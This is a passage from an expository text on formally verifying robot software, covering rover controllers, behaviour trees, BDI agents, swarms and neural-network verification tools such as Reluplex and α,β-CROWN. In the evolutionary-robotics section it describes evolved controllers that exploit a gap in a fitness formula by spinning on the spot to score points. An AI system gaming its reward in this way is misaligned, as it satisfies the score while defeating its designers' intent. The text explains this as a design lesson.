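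The software controlled an arm with extra joints, so that the others could compensate if one failed. The original was a conventional C++ program. Sharygina and colleagues first rebuilt the subsystem as a set of communicating state machines, but its state space was still too large to check. Objects in the program could read and change each other's variables, so nobody could examine one part without the rest. Hardware designers seldom have this problem, because the modules of a chip are physically separate and communicate only through defined connections.

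The team therefore imposed similar rules on the software. Objects could access each other's data only by sending messages, and any shared value needed its own object. A component had to contain the full definition of anything it declared. New object types could add to the behaviour of existing types but not change it. After a second redesign, the team could check parts of the system separately.

They checked a simplified version of the unit that calculates the arm's position. In the model, the arm moved in only one direction, and arbitrary small whole numbers stood in for the results of the geometry. One requirement was that the end of the arm moves only when the arm is in a valid position:

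□ (end of arm moving → arm valid)

It failed because the two processes ran at the same time, so the end of the arm could start to move before the program updated the arm's status. The designers had expected the update to happen first.

The checker also found a fault in the recovery procedure. If joint 1 goes past its limit, the program locks it there and recalculates joint 2. If joint 2 then goes past its own limit, the program locks joint 2 and recalculates joint 1. If no solution exists, this cycle repeats forever. The original developers' tests had missed both errors, and so had simulations of the new design. The team added a component to manage recovery and more messages to coordinate the arm with its joints. They left verification of the complete controller for later work.

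### The Dala rover

Sharygina and colleagues had to redesign existing software before they could check it. The French laboratory LAAS instead built the necessary structure from the start into its tools, which generate software and formal models from one description. In *Toward a More Dependable Software Architecture for Autonomous Robots*, Bensalem, Gallien and colleagues asked whether engineers could guarantee that a service robot would never open its gripper while holding a cup of coffee, and concluded that no robot architecture of the time allowed a clear answer. Their most complex experiments used between half a million and a million lines of source code.

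In *A Verifiable and Correct-by-Construction Controller for Robot Functional Levels*, Bensalem, de Silva and colleagues (2013) applied their approach to the functional layer of Dala, a four-wheeled rover. This is the lowest layer of the rover's software, and it contains modules for parts and tasks such as the laser scanner, the obstacle map, navigation and the wheels. Engineers describe each module in a tool called GenoM, and another program translates the description into BIP, a language for systems made of many small state machines. BIP's connectors specify which transitions may happen, which must happen together, and under what conditions.

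Engineers then add safety rules as further connectors. One rule prevents the wheels from starting while a high-resolution camera is taking a picture. Another rejects any command to drive until the speed has been set. While the rover runs, a program called the BIP engine works out which transitions the rules allow and carries out only those.

The researchers call the result "correct by construction", meaning only that the rules hold whatever commands the higher layers send, even if those layers have bugs. The guarantee doesn't cover the C and C++ functions inside the modules, so the obstacle-avoidance code could still calculate a bad direction. The rover could also stop working, because a strict set of rules can leave it with no permitted transition.

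A sensible rule about old data caused a deadlock. The rule made the navigation module wait for a new obstacle map whenever the current one was too old. But all the modules shared a clock that could advance only when each of them was ready, so the waiting module stopped the clock, and the mapping module couldn't run to produce a new map. The researchers first tried cancelling the drive command whenever the map was too old, but the checker found another deadlock, which occurred when the command was already being cancelled. In the version that worked, the rover cancels the command only if the command is still running.

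To find these deadlocks, Bensalem and colleagues used D-Finder, which avoids listing the states one by one. For each component, it calculates a set of states that includes every state the component can reach. It then derives constraints from the connectors and tests whether any deadlock is consistent with these sets and constraints. If none is, the system is free of deadlocks. Any deadlock that passes the test may still be a false alarm, so the tool has to refine its sets or examine the suspect state more closely.

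D-Finder took between 14 seconds and 14 minutes to check each of 13 modules. It then checked five modules together in about five minutes, although their 171 components had 2.9 × 10^90 combined states, too many to cover by testing. The result applies only to deadlocks in the coordination between modules, which are a small part of what could go wrong with the rover.

The BIP version used about ten times as much processor time as the ordinary GenoM version, because the engine recalculates the permitted transitions at every step. A short mission still took about four and a half minutes with either version, since the rover spent most of that time moving or sending pictures. The researchers left out the safety rules to make the comparison fair, so it doesn't measure the overhead the rules add.

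### Behaviour trees compared with state machines

Serbinowska and colleagues write that behaviour trees have replaced many hand-written state machines in robotics, partly because they avoid the rapid growth in transitions as modes are added. A tree with 20 nodes has 19 links, while a state machine with 20 modes can have up to 380 transitions between them. This makes trees easier to edit and reuse. Testing whether they also lead to fewer errors would require building the same robots both ways.

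The difference matters less for verification, because a model checker converts both designs into states and transitions. Serbinowska and colleagues' tool, BehaVerify, translates a behaviour tree for the model checker nuXmv. It computes the combined effect of a whole tick and treats it as one step, whereas the simplest translation makes each visit to a node a separate step. For a test tree with 263 nodes, BehaVerify's method reduced the total state space from about 10^68 states to 1,032, and the time to check a CTL property from 53 seconds to 0.11. BehaVerify checked a tree with 2,055 nodes in 2.2 seconds for a CTL property and 154 seconds for an LTL one. The simple translation exceeded the five-minute limit on every tree with more than 500 nodes.

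Those test trees had very little data, which made them easier to verify than a real robot's tree. A drone controller with only about 30 nodes took 87 seconds to check for a single property, that the drone stays within its height limits. The model recorded the drone's position on a three-dimensional grid, which gave it about 7.5 million reachable states. The number and range of a tree's variables are therefore a better guide to how hard it is to verify than the number of nodes.

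BehaVerify also found an error in that drone's tree, which came from an earlier study. The drone was supposed to land as soon as its battery became critical. The tree used a type of sequence that remembers which child was running and resumes there on the next tick. If the battery was low, the drone began to navigate. If the battery then became critical, the sequence resumed navigation and skipped the battery check. The earlier study's specification didn't include the battery, so its tool didn't report the error.

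A node with memory is in effect a small state machine that doesn't appear in the drawing of the tree. Serbinowska and colleagues rewrote the tree so that it stored what those nodes had remembered in ordinary variables and rechecked its conditions on each tick. The height check then took 0.48 seconds, and the model had about 95,000 reachable states. Engineers should avoid nodes with memory where they can in robots that need verification.

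The same node can also mean different things in different software. In PyTrees, the library that BehaVerify follows, a plain sequence starts again from its first child on every tick. BehaviorTree.cpp, which Nav2 uses, calls that a reactive sequence, and its sequence with memory has no direct equivalent in PyTrees. A property proved for a tree in one library may therefore not hold for a tree that looks identical in the other.

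BehaVerify assumes that nothing in the environment changes during a tick and that every node responds immediately. In practice, a person can step in front of the parcel robot just after the tick has checked "person near?". The robot then responds one tick later, so the stopping-distance calculation has to include that delay. The tool also can't model nodes that run truly in parallel, so it would miss a race like the one over the arm if two branches ran as separate threads.

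BehaVerify can also generate Python code from the description it checks, and the team has used it on underwater vehicles and quadcopters. It generates a Haskell version too, so that engineers can test whether the versions behave alike, though such tests can't prove that they do. *A Summary of Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) calls the step from model to code the "last link" and lists it among the field's main limitations.

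### Checking plans instead of planners

A planner is much harder to verify than a state machine or a behaviour tree, because it composes new behaviour for each task. To prove it correct, engineers would have to show that it returns a valid plan for every map, starting situation and goal. With ten actions available at each step, there are 10^20 possible sequences of 20 actions, so the planner may use complicated shortcuts to choose which ones to examine, and the proof would have to cover those shortcuts too.

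Checking one finished plan is far easier. Suppose the parcel robot's planner returns these steps: drive to the shelf, pick up the parcel, drive to the door, press the button, drive through. A checker starts with the current facts and goes through the plan once. At each step it confirms that the preconditions hold and then updates the facts. Picking up the parcel fills the gripper, but pressing the button requires an empty one, so the checker rejects the plan. A 20-step plan needs only 20 checks, and the checker is a short program that engineers can verify thoroughly. Engineers can check a route the same way, by testing each segment against the map.

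This check works no matter what produced the plan, including a language model. But it cannot make the planner find a plan. A planner that always returned "no plan found" would never cause an unsafe action, but the parcel would never leave the shelf. Showing that the planner finds a plan whenever one exists requires verifying the planner itself or testing it on many problems.

Actions with uncertain results also make plans harder to check. If each of ten actions can either succeed or fail, there are up to 1,024 outcomes, and the plan needs a safe response to each. The tool used to check such a plan is a model checker. Bensalem and colleagues cite CIRCA, a planner that works this way. It turns a description of the tasks and their deadlines into a state machine with clocks, which engineers can check before the robot uses it.

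All these checks rely on accurate descriptions of the actions. If pressing the button doesn't always open the door, a plan can pass every check and still leave the robot facing a closed door. The robot should therefore test whether each action had its expected effect, and plan again if it didn't.

### Agents with explicit beliefs

A BDI agent chooses among plans that people wrote in advance, so its program is easier to analyse than a planner's. Its choices also depend on beliefs that engineers can inspect. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) uses these beliefs to avoid modelling the outside world. It replaces the ordinary safety property □ ¬bad (nothing bad ever happens) with □ B ¬bad (the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening), which concerns only the agent's own decisions and beliefs.

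To check an agent, researchers first work out from its program what information could reach it from outside. The model checker then tries every combination of these inputs at every step. Ten yes/no inputs, for example, give 1,024 combinations per step. Because the checker includes even impossible patterns of inputs, the result doesn't depend on assumptions about the world.

*Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016) applied the method to cars that join and leave a convoy. To join, a car sends a request to the lead vehicle and waits. Once the leader agrees, a human driver can change lanes by hand. The agent then switches on automatic speed control, and adds automatic steering once the car is less than 20 metres from the one in front. One requirement was that the car must not start to change lanes before the leader agrees.

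The program's plan for changing lanes has a guard that lets it run only if the agent believes the leader has agreed. A tool called AJPF checks the agent's actual code by going through all its possible executions, and can prove that the agent never starts the manoeuvre without that belief. The proof still holds if a faulty radio message creates the belief, but the agent will then start the manoeuvre without the leader's agreement.

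*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) gives another example of a property AJPF can check: that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal. A robot with an inaccurate position estimate could satisfy this property while in the wrong room.

To say anything about the world, engineers have to add an assumption about sensing. For the parcel robot, the argument would have three lines:

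1. □ (agent believes a person is in the way → robot commands a stop)
2. □ (a person is in the way → agent believes a person is in the way)
3. Therefore □ (a person is in the way → robot commands a stop)

AJPF can prove line 1. Line 2 concerns the scanner and the software that interprets it, so it needs other evidence, usually from tests. Line 3 covers only the issuing of a command, so the braking proofs have to cover what happens next. Dennis and colleagues regard this separation as an advantage because it shows anyone relying on the proof what it assumes about the world. They also argue that regulators will ask whether an agent that replaces a pilot or driver would make the decisions a person would make with the same information, and that the separation lets this question be answered. That is a reasonable standard for judging decisions, but a passenger's safety also depends on the information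 being correct.

Checking the actual code removes the gap between model and program, but it is slow. AJPF runs on top of Java PathFinder, an already slow checker for Java programs, and is at least ten times slower. Kamali and colleagues judged it too slow to check the whole convoy, so they used it on one agent at a time. Because AJPF also can't handle timing, they used a second tool, Uppaal, to check the timing of the whole convoy with a simplified model of each agent. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) added a model of the road space that each car occupies or intends to move into.

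Engineers can reduce the computation needed by using AJPF only to extract a model of the agent and then checking that model with a faster tool. *Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers* (Dennis, Fisher and Webster, 2013) does this with SPIN and with Prism, which calculates probabilities. Engineers can also keep the agent small. *Safe-ROS*, a 2025 architecture for safety-critical robots, uses a model-checked BDI agent only as a safety function alongside the main controller.

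A third option is to restrict what the agent's program may contain. *Reducing complexity of autonomous control agents for verifiability* (2016) defines a limited type of agent whose decisions fit a Markov chain, a model in which each state has fixed probabilities for what comes next. Prism can then calculate, before the robot runs, how likely the agent is to complete a task. The proof assumes that sensor events and the results of actions are statistically independent. A dirty scanner breaks that assumption, because if it misses a person once, it will probably miss them again on the next reading.

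## Behaviour-based controllers and swarms

A behaviour-based controller consists of many small programs called behaviours, which run at the same time and each link a few sensor readings to a movement. The robot's actions depend on how the behaviours combine. Unlike the controllers in the previous section, a behaviour-based controller has no tree, plan, list of rules or similar that an engineer can read to find out what the robot will do next.

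### Subsumption

The best-known design of this kind is the subsumption architecture, which the roboticist Rodney Brooks described in *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986). Most designers at the time divided a robot's software into stages such as sensing, mapping, planning and motor control, and the robot needed every stage before it could move. Brooks instead built layers that each produce a complete kind of conduct. His robot Allen, which was about 43 centimetres wide and had a ring of twelve sonar sensors, had three:

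1. The bottom layer avoids contact. It treats each obstacle as pushing the robot away, with a force that falls with the square of the distance, and drives the robot away if the total force is large enough. A separate module halts the robot if something is directly ahead.
2. The middle layer makes the robot wander. It picks a new heading about every ten seconds and bends it away from obstacles.
3. The top layer explores, by looking for distant open space and steering towards it.

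The modules in each layer are finite state machines that send messages along fixed connections. A higher layer takes control through extra connections to a lower one. It can suppress a module's input by replacing the normal signal with its own for a set time, or inhibit a module's output by blocking it for a set time. When the middle layer produces a heading, for example, it suppresses the bottom layer's command to run away. Nothing suppresses the halting module, so it keeps working.

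Brooks debugged each layer thoroughly before adding the next and never altered it afterwards. Even so, only some of what engineers prove about the bottom layer stays true when the middle layer is added. The halting rule still holds because its connections don't change. The claim that the robot moves away from anyone who approaches depends on a command that the middle layer replaces, so engineers would have to prove it again for the two layers together.

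Each module is easy to check, since none needs more than 16 states plus a few variables. But Allen's three layers contain 14 modules, which gives up to 7 × 10^16 combinations of states, another case of state explosion. The modules also run without a common clock and often lose messages, so a model has to allow for many possible sequences of events.

The main difficulty is that no part of the program states what the whole robot will do, and a faster computer wouldn't change that. Researchers call the robot's overall conduct emergent because it arises from the behaviours' interaction with each other and with the surroundings. To verify it, engineers have to write the requirement separately and include the surroundings in the model. Brooks relied on trials instead. His robot Allen ran for several hours without a collision, although the people around it took care to move slowly.

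### Two correct behaviours that trap a robot

Suppose a small robot has two behaviours. "Seek light" drives it towards a lamp at 0.25 metres per second. "Avoid obstacles" takes over when the sonar measures 0.5 metres or less and reverses the robot at the same speed for two seconds. The lamp stands behind a glass wall with an open door a few metres to the left.

| Time | Distance from the glass | Behaviour in control | What the robot does next |
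|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1.0 m | Seek light | Drives forward |
| 2 s | 0.5 m | Avoid obstacles | Reverses |
| 4 s | 1.0 m | Seek light | Drives forward |
| 6 s | 0.5 m | Avoid obstacles | Reverses |

After four seconds the robot is back where it started, with the same behaviour in control, so it repeats the cycle forever. Both behaviours meet their specifications. The robot never touches the glass, and it heads for the lamp whenever "seek light" is in control. But it never reaches the lamp. In an open room the same program would get it there, so engineers can't tell from the program alone whether the robot will succeed.

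Allen sometimes got stuck in a similar way. If a sonar error made it choose a goal beyond a wall, the pull of the goal could nearly cancel the push of the wall, and the robot stood still. Another module then detected that the robot was idle and started a search for a new goal. That module wouldn't help the robot at the glass, which keeps moving.

Engineers could make the robot turn 30 degrees after each reverse, which might get it past a flat wall but leave it trapped in an alcove. A random turn would make escape more likely, but then the engineers could state only a probability of success.

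### Checking a network of 400 behaviours

Larger robots have far more connections that designers can get wrong. *Analysis and Verification of Complex Robot Systems using Behaviour-Based Control* (Kiekbusch, 2016) studies RAVON, a 750-kilogram off-road robot whose control network has more than 400 components. Each behaviour receives a stimulation s and an inhibition i, both between 0 and 1, and its influence can't exceed s(1 − i), so a fully stimulated behaviour with an inhibition of 0.8 has an influence of at most 0.2. When several behaviours compete, another component can pass on the output of the most active one.

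RAVON has separate behaviours that slow it down for obstacles on the left, in the centre and on the right, repeated for different sensors and detection methods. If an engineer forgot to connect the behaviour that detects water on the right, the robot would still pass every test that had no puddle on that side. It might even pass some tests that did have one, if another detector reacted to the puddle. Kiekbusch points out that such redundancy can hide faults from testers.

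Kiekbusch combined several methods to find such faults. A structural analysis checks the network's connections against a set of rules. Fault trees start from a hazard, such as a collision, and work back to the combinations of events that could cause it. A third tool searches recordings of test runs for patterns. Since none of these can prove that faults are absent, Kiekbusch also translated the behaviours into models for the model checker Uppaal, and added models of the sensors, their failures and the robot's surroundings. These additions supply the kind of information missing from the glass-wall program, but they cover a glass wall only if someone thinks to include one.

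Checking large networks took too much time and memory, so Kiekbusch reduced the network before each check by removing parts irrelevant to the property and simplifying others. This makes the method practical for properties such as whether the robot slows down for an obstacle ahead, but it doesn't produce a single proof about everything the 400 components can do together.

### Predicting how often a mission will succeed

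Researchers at Fordham University and the Georgia Institute of Technology developed a tool called VIPARS that estimates the probability of success without listing states. It works on missions that engineers build from a library of behaviours, in four steps:

1. Engineers describe the behaviours, the robot and its surroundings in a process algebra, a notation for programs that run in parallel and exchange messages. Each one is a loop.
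2. The tool matches the messages between the loops and merges them into one larger loop. If it can't match them, the method doesn't apply.
3. It derives a function that gives the value of every variable after one pass through the loop from the values before it.
4. It turns this function into a dynamic Bayesian network, which links the probabilities of the variables at one step to those at the next.

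The remaining calculation is called filtering. Suppose a robot has to stop within 0.5 metres of a mark 9 metres away. It moves 1 metre per step, with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.1 metres. After nine steps its average position is at the mark and the standard deviation is 0.3 metres, because the standard deviation of independent errors grows with the square root of the number of steps. If the errors follow a bell curve, the robot has about a 90% chance of being close enough. Doubling the error at each step cuts that to about 60%. VIPARS does this calculation with more complicated distributions, and accepts the mission if the probability passes a chosen threshold before time runs out.

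The researchers tested the predictions on a four-wheeled Pioneer 3-AT robot, after measuring its motion and sensing errors on an indoor floor.

| Mission | Predicted success | Success in real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Follow waypoints up a ramp, along a 40-metre hallway and into a room | 72% | 28 of 40 (70%) |
| Find a red bucket in a 10 by 12 metre room within 60 seconds | 85% | 88 of 106 (83%) |

The first prediction is the product of the probabilities for five waypoints. The lowest was 81%, for the third waypoint, and the real robot most often failed at a corner near there. An engineer could have used the prediction to improve that part of the route beforehand. However, the model of this mission had no walls, so it could predict the robot drifting off course but not getting stuck at the corner.

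Both predictions are close, but the number of runs limits how precisely they can be checked. With 28 successes in 40 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 55% to 82%. For the search mission it is 75% to 89%. The first prediction could therefore be off by more than ten percentage points without the error being detectable from the runs. The search room was also empty except for items along its walls, so the result provides little evidence about cluttered buildings.

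### Model checking a swarm

In a robot swarm, the interacting behaviours run on separate robots, but the requirement applies to the whole group. Winfield, Sa and colleagues note in *On Formal Specification of Emergent Behaviours in Swarm Robotic Systems* that what a swarm will do is very difficult to specify in terms of what each robot does.

The alpha algorithm is one of the simplest ways to keep a swarm together. Each robot drives forward and counts the robots within radio range. If the count falls below a threshold, called alpha, the robot turns round. Once it has enough neighbours again, it turns in a random direction so that the swarm doesn't clump together.

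Dixon, Winfield and colleagues, in *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems*, used a model checker to test whether every robot that loses contact eventually regains it. In their model, the robots move on a square grid whose opposite edges join. Each has a position, one of four directions and one of two modes, so a robot on a 5 by 5 grid has 25 × 4 × 2 = 200 possible states. The last two rows of this table extend the same formula to larger swarms:

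| Robots | Grid | Combined states |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 × 5 | 40,000 |
| 3 | 5 × 5 | 8 million |
| 3 | 8 × 8 | 134 million |
| 10 | 5 × 5 | about 10^23 |
| 40 | 8 × 8 | about 2 × 10^108 |

Earlier experiments with the algorithm typically used 40 robots, but Dixon and colleagues could check only two or three. With two robots moving in step, the property held on every grid they tried, and each check took less than two seconds. With three robots, the property failed, and some checks took hours.

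In one counterexample, two robots travel north together while the third starts beside them, heading south. After one step the third robot loses contact and turns round. It then follows the others at the same speed, so it never catches up. The other two still have each other as neighbours, so neither turns back. Neither a longer radio range nor raising alpha to two removed the problem. The algorithm's designer already knew of this weakness and had corrected it in a later version, but the model checker confirmed it with only three robots and showed the exact steps.

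The results also depended on how the model handled time. When the robots took turns to move, the property failed even for two robots. Dixon and colleagues rejected that version because real robots move at almost the same speed and check for neighbours several times per step. This is reasonable, but the successful two-robot result therefore depends on a judgement about the hardware. The property would also be too weak for a larger swarm, because with alpha set to one, four robots could split into two pairs and drive apart while every robot still had a neighbour.

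### Larger swarms

*A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2015) presents a way to check swarms of any size by modelling a few robots individually and representing all the others by the set of states that at least one of them occupies. The set doesn't record how many robots are in each state, so the model doesn't grow with the swarm. The abstraction is sound, so a property that holds in the model holds for every larger swarm of identical robots, but a property that fails in the model may still hold in the swarm.

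Population-level models instead record how many robots are in each mode. If 20 robots can each be resting, searching or carrying food, there are about 3.5 billion ways to assign modes to individual robots but only 231 possible sets of totals. Dixon and colleagues describe earlier work that used these counts with the probabilistic model checker Prism to calculate properties such as a swarm's energy. These models suit questions about averages, but they leave out the robots' positions, so they can't show whether two robots will collide or one will get lost.

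Collisions are easier to check for while the swarm is operating, because engineers can check each pair of robots separately. In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026), each drone calculates a box containing every position it could reach in the next four seconds and broadcasts that box to the others. If two boxes overlap, the drones take avoiding action. The team made 140 outdoor drone flights, including six swarm flights with eight drones, and the swarm avoided all collisions.

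A check took about half a second, mostly for the broadcast, so the guarantee depends on the radio as well as the geometry. The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the swarm completes its task. Still, this evidence is more realistic than most swarm research provides. Phillips and colleagues surveyed 330 swarm papers and found that only 8% included outdoor experiments and only 1% used more than three drones.

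### Does redundancy make up for weaker proofs?

Defenders of these designs argue that they need less proof because they tolerate faults. Brooks expected fault tolerance in a single robot because different layers can use different sensors without combining them all in one central model, and because the lower layers keep working if a higher one fails to produce a result in time. The second reason holds when the higher layer stops sending output, but a layer that keeps sending a wrong heading continues to suppress the layer below.

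The argument for swarms is that if one robot fails, the others can carry on. Winfield and Nembrini (2006), in *Safety in Numbers*, observed that researchers often claimed this robustness but less often supported it with analysis or experiments. Later work found that a swarm's robustness depends on how its robots fail. According to Millard (2016), robots that fail completely do little harm, but partly failed robots can cause problems that adding more robots doesn't solve.

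The alpha algorithm shows how this can happen. If a robot loses all power, it stops answering radio messages and the others no longer count it as a neighbour. If only its wheels fail, it still answers, so the others still count it. A working robot with no other neighbour will turn back each time it leaves the broken robot's range, so it may never get far away.

Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, induced failures in a swarm and combined the results with reliability modelling. They found that with the worst kind of partial failure, reliability fell quickly as the swarm grew. Suppose, for example, that each robot has a 1% chance of failing during a mission. If failed robots do no harm and the task needs only eight of ten robots, the mission fails about once in 8,800 attempts. If a single partly failed robot can stop the whole swarm from completing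 the task, the mission fails 9.6% of the time with ten robots and 63% of the time with a hundred.

Redundancy therefore can't replace a demonstration of how the swarm responds to partly failed robots. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) notes that earlier research concluded that swarms need to actively detect and deal with faults to work unaided for long periods. Most work on fault detection has tested it with sudden faults, but a motor that slowly clogs with debris may affect the other robots long before it stops.

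## Neural networks and evolved controllers frozen before deployment

The designers of a swarm write each robot's rules, even if they can't foresee what the rules will produce together. The designers of a neural network instead choose its structure and a way of scoring its output, and a program adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until the score is high. Engineers can then freeze the weights before deployment, so the robot runs exactly the network they tested.

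A frozen network is a fixed formula. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results to a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. A very common function, ReLU, returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. An engineer could print the whole formula, but it might have millions of terms, and none of them would stand for "person" or "stop".

### How a score produces a controller

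In supervised learning, the score measures how closely the network's outputs match examples, such as recordings of a human driver. In reinforcement learning, the network controls a robot, often a simulated one, and receives a reward for good results. Artificial evolution tests a population of networks, copies the ones that score best, and makes small random changes to the copies.

Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1992), in *Issues in Evolutionary Robotics*, argued for evolving robot controllers because the number of possible interactions between a robot's modules grows much faster than the number of modules, so design by hand would soon reach its limits. They wrote that it might not be necessary to analyse how an evolved network works, as long as someone can assess how well the robot behaves. This approach makes controllers easier to build, but a verifier then has no design to check.

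Floreano and Mondada, in *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, evolved networks for a round robot 55 millimetres wide. In their first experiment the robot drove round a narrow corridor, and at each step it earned

V × (1 − √Δv) × (1 − i)

Here V is the average speed of the two wheels, Δv is the difference between their speeds, and i is the reading of the proximity sensor closest to an obstacle. All three range from 0 to 1, and a robot scored well by driving fast, straight and clear of the walls. In fewer than 100 generations, the best robots drove laps of the corridor without touching anything.

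For the second experiment, Floreano and Mondada removed the middle factor, leaving V × (1 − i), and gave the robot a simulated battery that lasted 50 steps. A black patch in one corner of the arena recharged the battery instantly, but the robot scored nothing while it was on the patch. After ten days of evolution, the robots regularly drove back to the patch, although the score had no term for recharging. Without recharging, a robot could score at most 50 points, one per step, but recharging let it keep scoring for up to 150 steps.

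Removing that factor also rewarded an unwanted behaviour. A robot spinning on the spot at full speed scores zero under the first formula, because its wheels turn in opposite directions and Δv is 1. Under the second formula, it scores nearly a full point per step if it is far from the walls. Floreano and Mondada noticed this, but their formula had only two variables, and such loopholes are harder to spot in a score with a dozen terms.

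To find out how the robot got back to the charger, the researchers had to record the network's activity while the robot drove. They concluded that the network had developed an internal map of the arena, which nobody had designed.

### Five problems with verifying learned models

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is identical to ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on using AI in safety-related systems. It lists five problems with verifying and validating models built from data. The examples here apply them to a parcel robot that uses a trained network to detect people.

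| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| No specification in advance | Engineers supply thousands of labelled images instead of a rule for what counts as a person |
| Behaviours that can't be separated | Training on extra images of wheelchair users changes weights that also help to detect children |
| Limited test coverage | Almost every line of the program runs on every image, so running them all reveals little |
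| Unpredictability | The network detects someone in one image and misses them in a nearly identical one |
| Drift | Staff get new uniforms that look like nothing in the training images |

In ordinary safety software, engineers give each hazard its own countermeasure and can test the countermeasures one at a time. A behaviour tree, for example, has a branch for low batteries and another for people nearby. In a neural network, every countermeasure is spread over the same weights, so engineers have to repeat all their checks after any retraining, even those for hazards unrelated to the new training data.

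The lack of branches also makes a standard measure of test coverage uninformative. Engineers often check what share of a program's branches their tests have exercised, because an untested branch may hide a fault. But a single image can exercise nearly all of a network's code, and the next image may still produce a dangerous output.

TR 5469 notes that the algorithm itself is deterministic even when people describe its output as unpredictable, so engineers can replay a failure if the weights are frozen. They still can't easily tell which other inputs would cause a failure. Freezing the weights also doesn't prevent drift, because the robot's surroundings keep changing.

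The seriousness of these problems depends largely on the network's inputs. If the inputs are a few physical quantities, such as distances and speeds, engineers can write a specification after training and try to prove that the network meets it. If the proof succeeds, test coverage no longer matters for that property.

### Proving a property of a network

Network verification checks whether any input that satisfies condition P produces an output that violates condition Q. The property holds if no such input exists. Otherwise, a verification tool tries to find one and print it as a counterexample.

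Consider a network with one input x, two ReLU units and one output:

y = ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2x)

Let P be "x is between 0 and 1" and Q be "y is at most 1.5". The simplest method, interval bounds, calculates the range of each unit separately. For x between 0 and 1, both 2x − 1 and 1 − 2x lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1. The method therefore shows only that their sum is at most 2, which isn't enough to prove Q.

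The bound is too loose because the two units can't both reach 1 at the same x. The first reaches 1 only at x = 1, and the second only at x = 0. Splitting the range at x = 0.5 tightens the bound. Below 0.5, the first unit gives zero and the second gives at most 1. Above 0.5, it is the other way round. So y is at most 1 in both halves, and Q holds.

A unit is undecided if its sum can be positive or negative within the range. Splitting an undecided unit creates two simpler cases, one where it passes its sum on and one where it outputs zero. With n undecided units there can be 2^n combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 units.

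Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Their proof uses ReLU units to compute logical operations. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) equals 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Combining such expressions turns a logic puzzle into a network whose output can reach a certain value only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast verifier for all networks would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which no known method can do.

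Many networks are much easier to verify than the worst case, and better bounds can make splitting unnecessary. For a sum z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never exceeds the line (z + 1)/2. Replacing both units in the example with their lines gives x for the first and 1 − x for the second, so y is at most x + (1 − x) = 1. This proves the property without splitting, because the bounds are expressed in terms of x and the x terms cancel. Modern tools compute linear bounds like these through the whole network and split only the units where the bounds are still too loose.

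### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

Katz and colleagues tested their tool, Reluplex, on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The 45 networks took up less than 3 megabytes and replaced a table of advice of more than 2 gigabytes, whose size was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It outputs scores for five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

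The original system had gone through 1.5 million simulated encounters. Reluplex instead checked ten properties over whole ranges of inputs, including these:

| Property | Result in 2017 | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | Proved for 41 networks, timed out for 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-ranked advice | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
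| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Proved for 42 networks in each version | 11 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proved for the 1 network tested | 5 hours |
| With large vertical separation and previous advice of "weak left", the advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | False for the 1 network tested | 11 hours |

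The last property was false because the networks disagreed with the original table, an error the researchers planned to correct by retraining. The second property was false because it was poorly specified. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so they may keep recommending a turn when the intruder is already far away, which the researchers decided was acceptable. The properties written for a network therefore need validation too.

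Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu checks within the limit of 116 seconds per check. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, finished many of them in about two seconds. This speed also makes it quicker to repeat every check after retraining. The competition grew from eight teams in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, to 13 tools a year later.

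The main track in 2026 had 3,373 checks, and α,β-CROWN solved 94% of them, either by proving the property or by finding a counterexample. Its results varied widely between types of network:

| Networks | Weights and constants in each | Checks | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGGNet-16, a photo classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
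| TinyImageNet photo classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Small vision transformers | about 70,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The difficulty of verifying a network depends more on the size of the input region being checked than on the size of the network. VGGNet-16 is about 10,000 times as large as an ACAS Xu network, but some of its checks changed only a single pixel of the input, which fixes most units as either on or off and leaves fewer cases to check. In one of the 2017 tests, Reluplex took six seconds to prove that ACAS Xu's advice stayed the same within a small region around a chosen input, and four hours for a region extending ten times as far in each direction.

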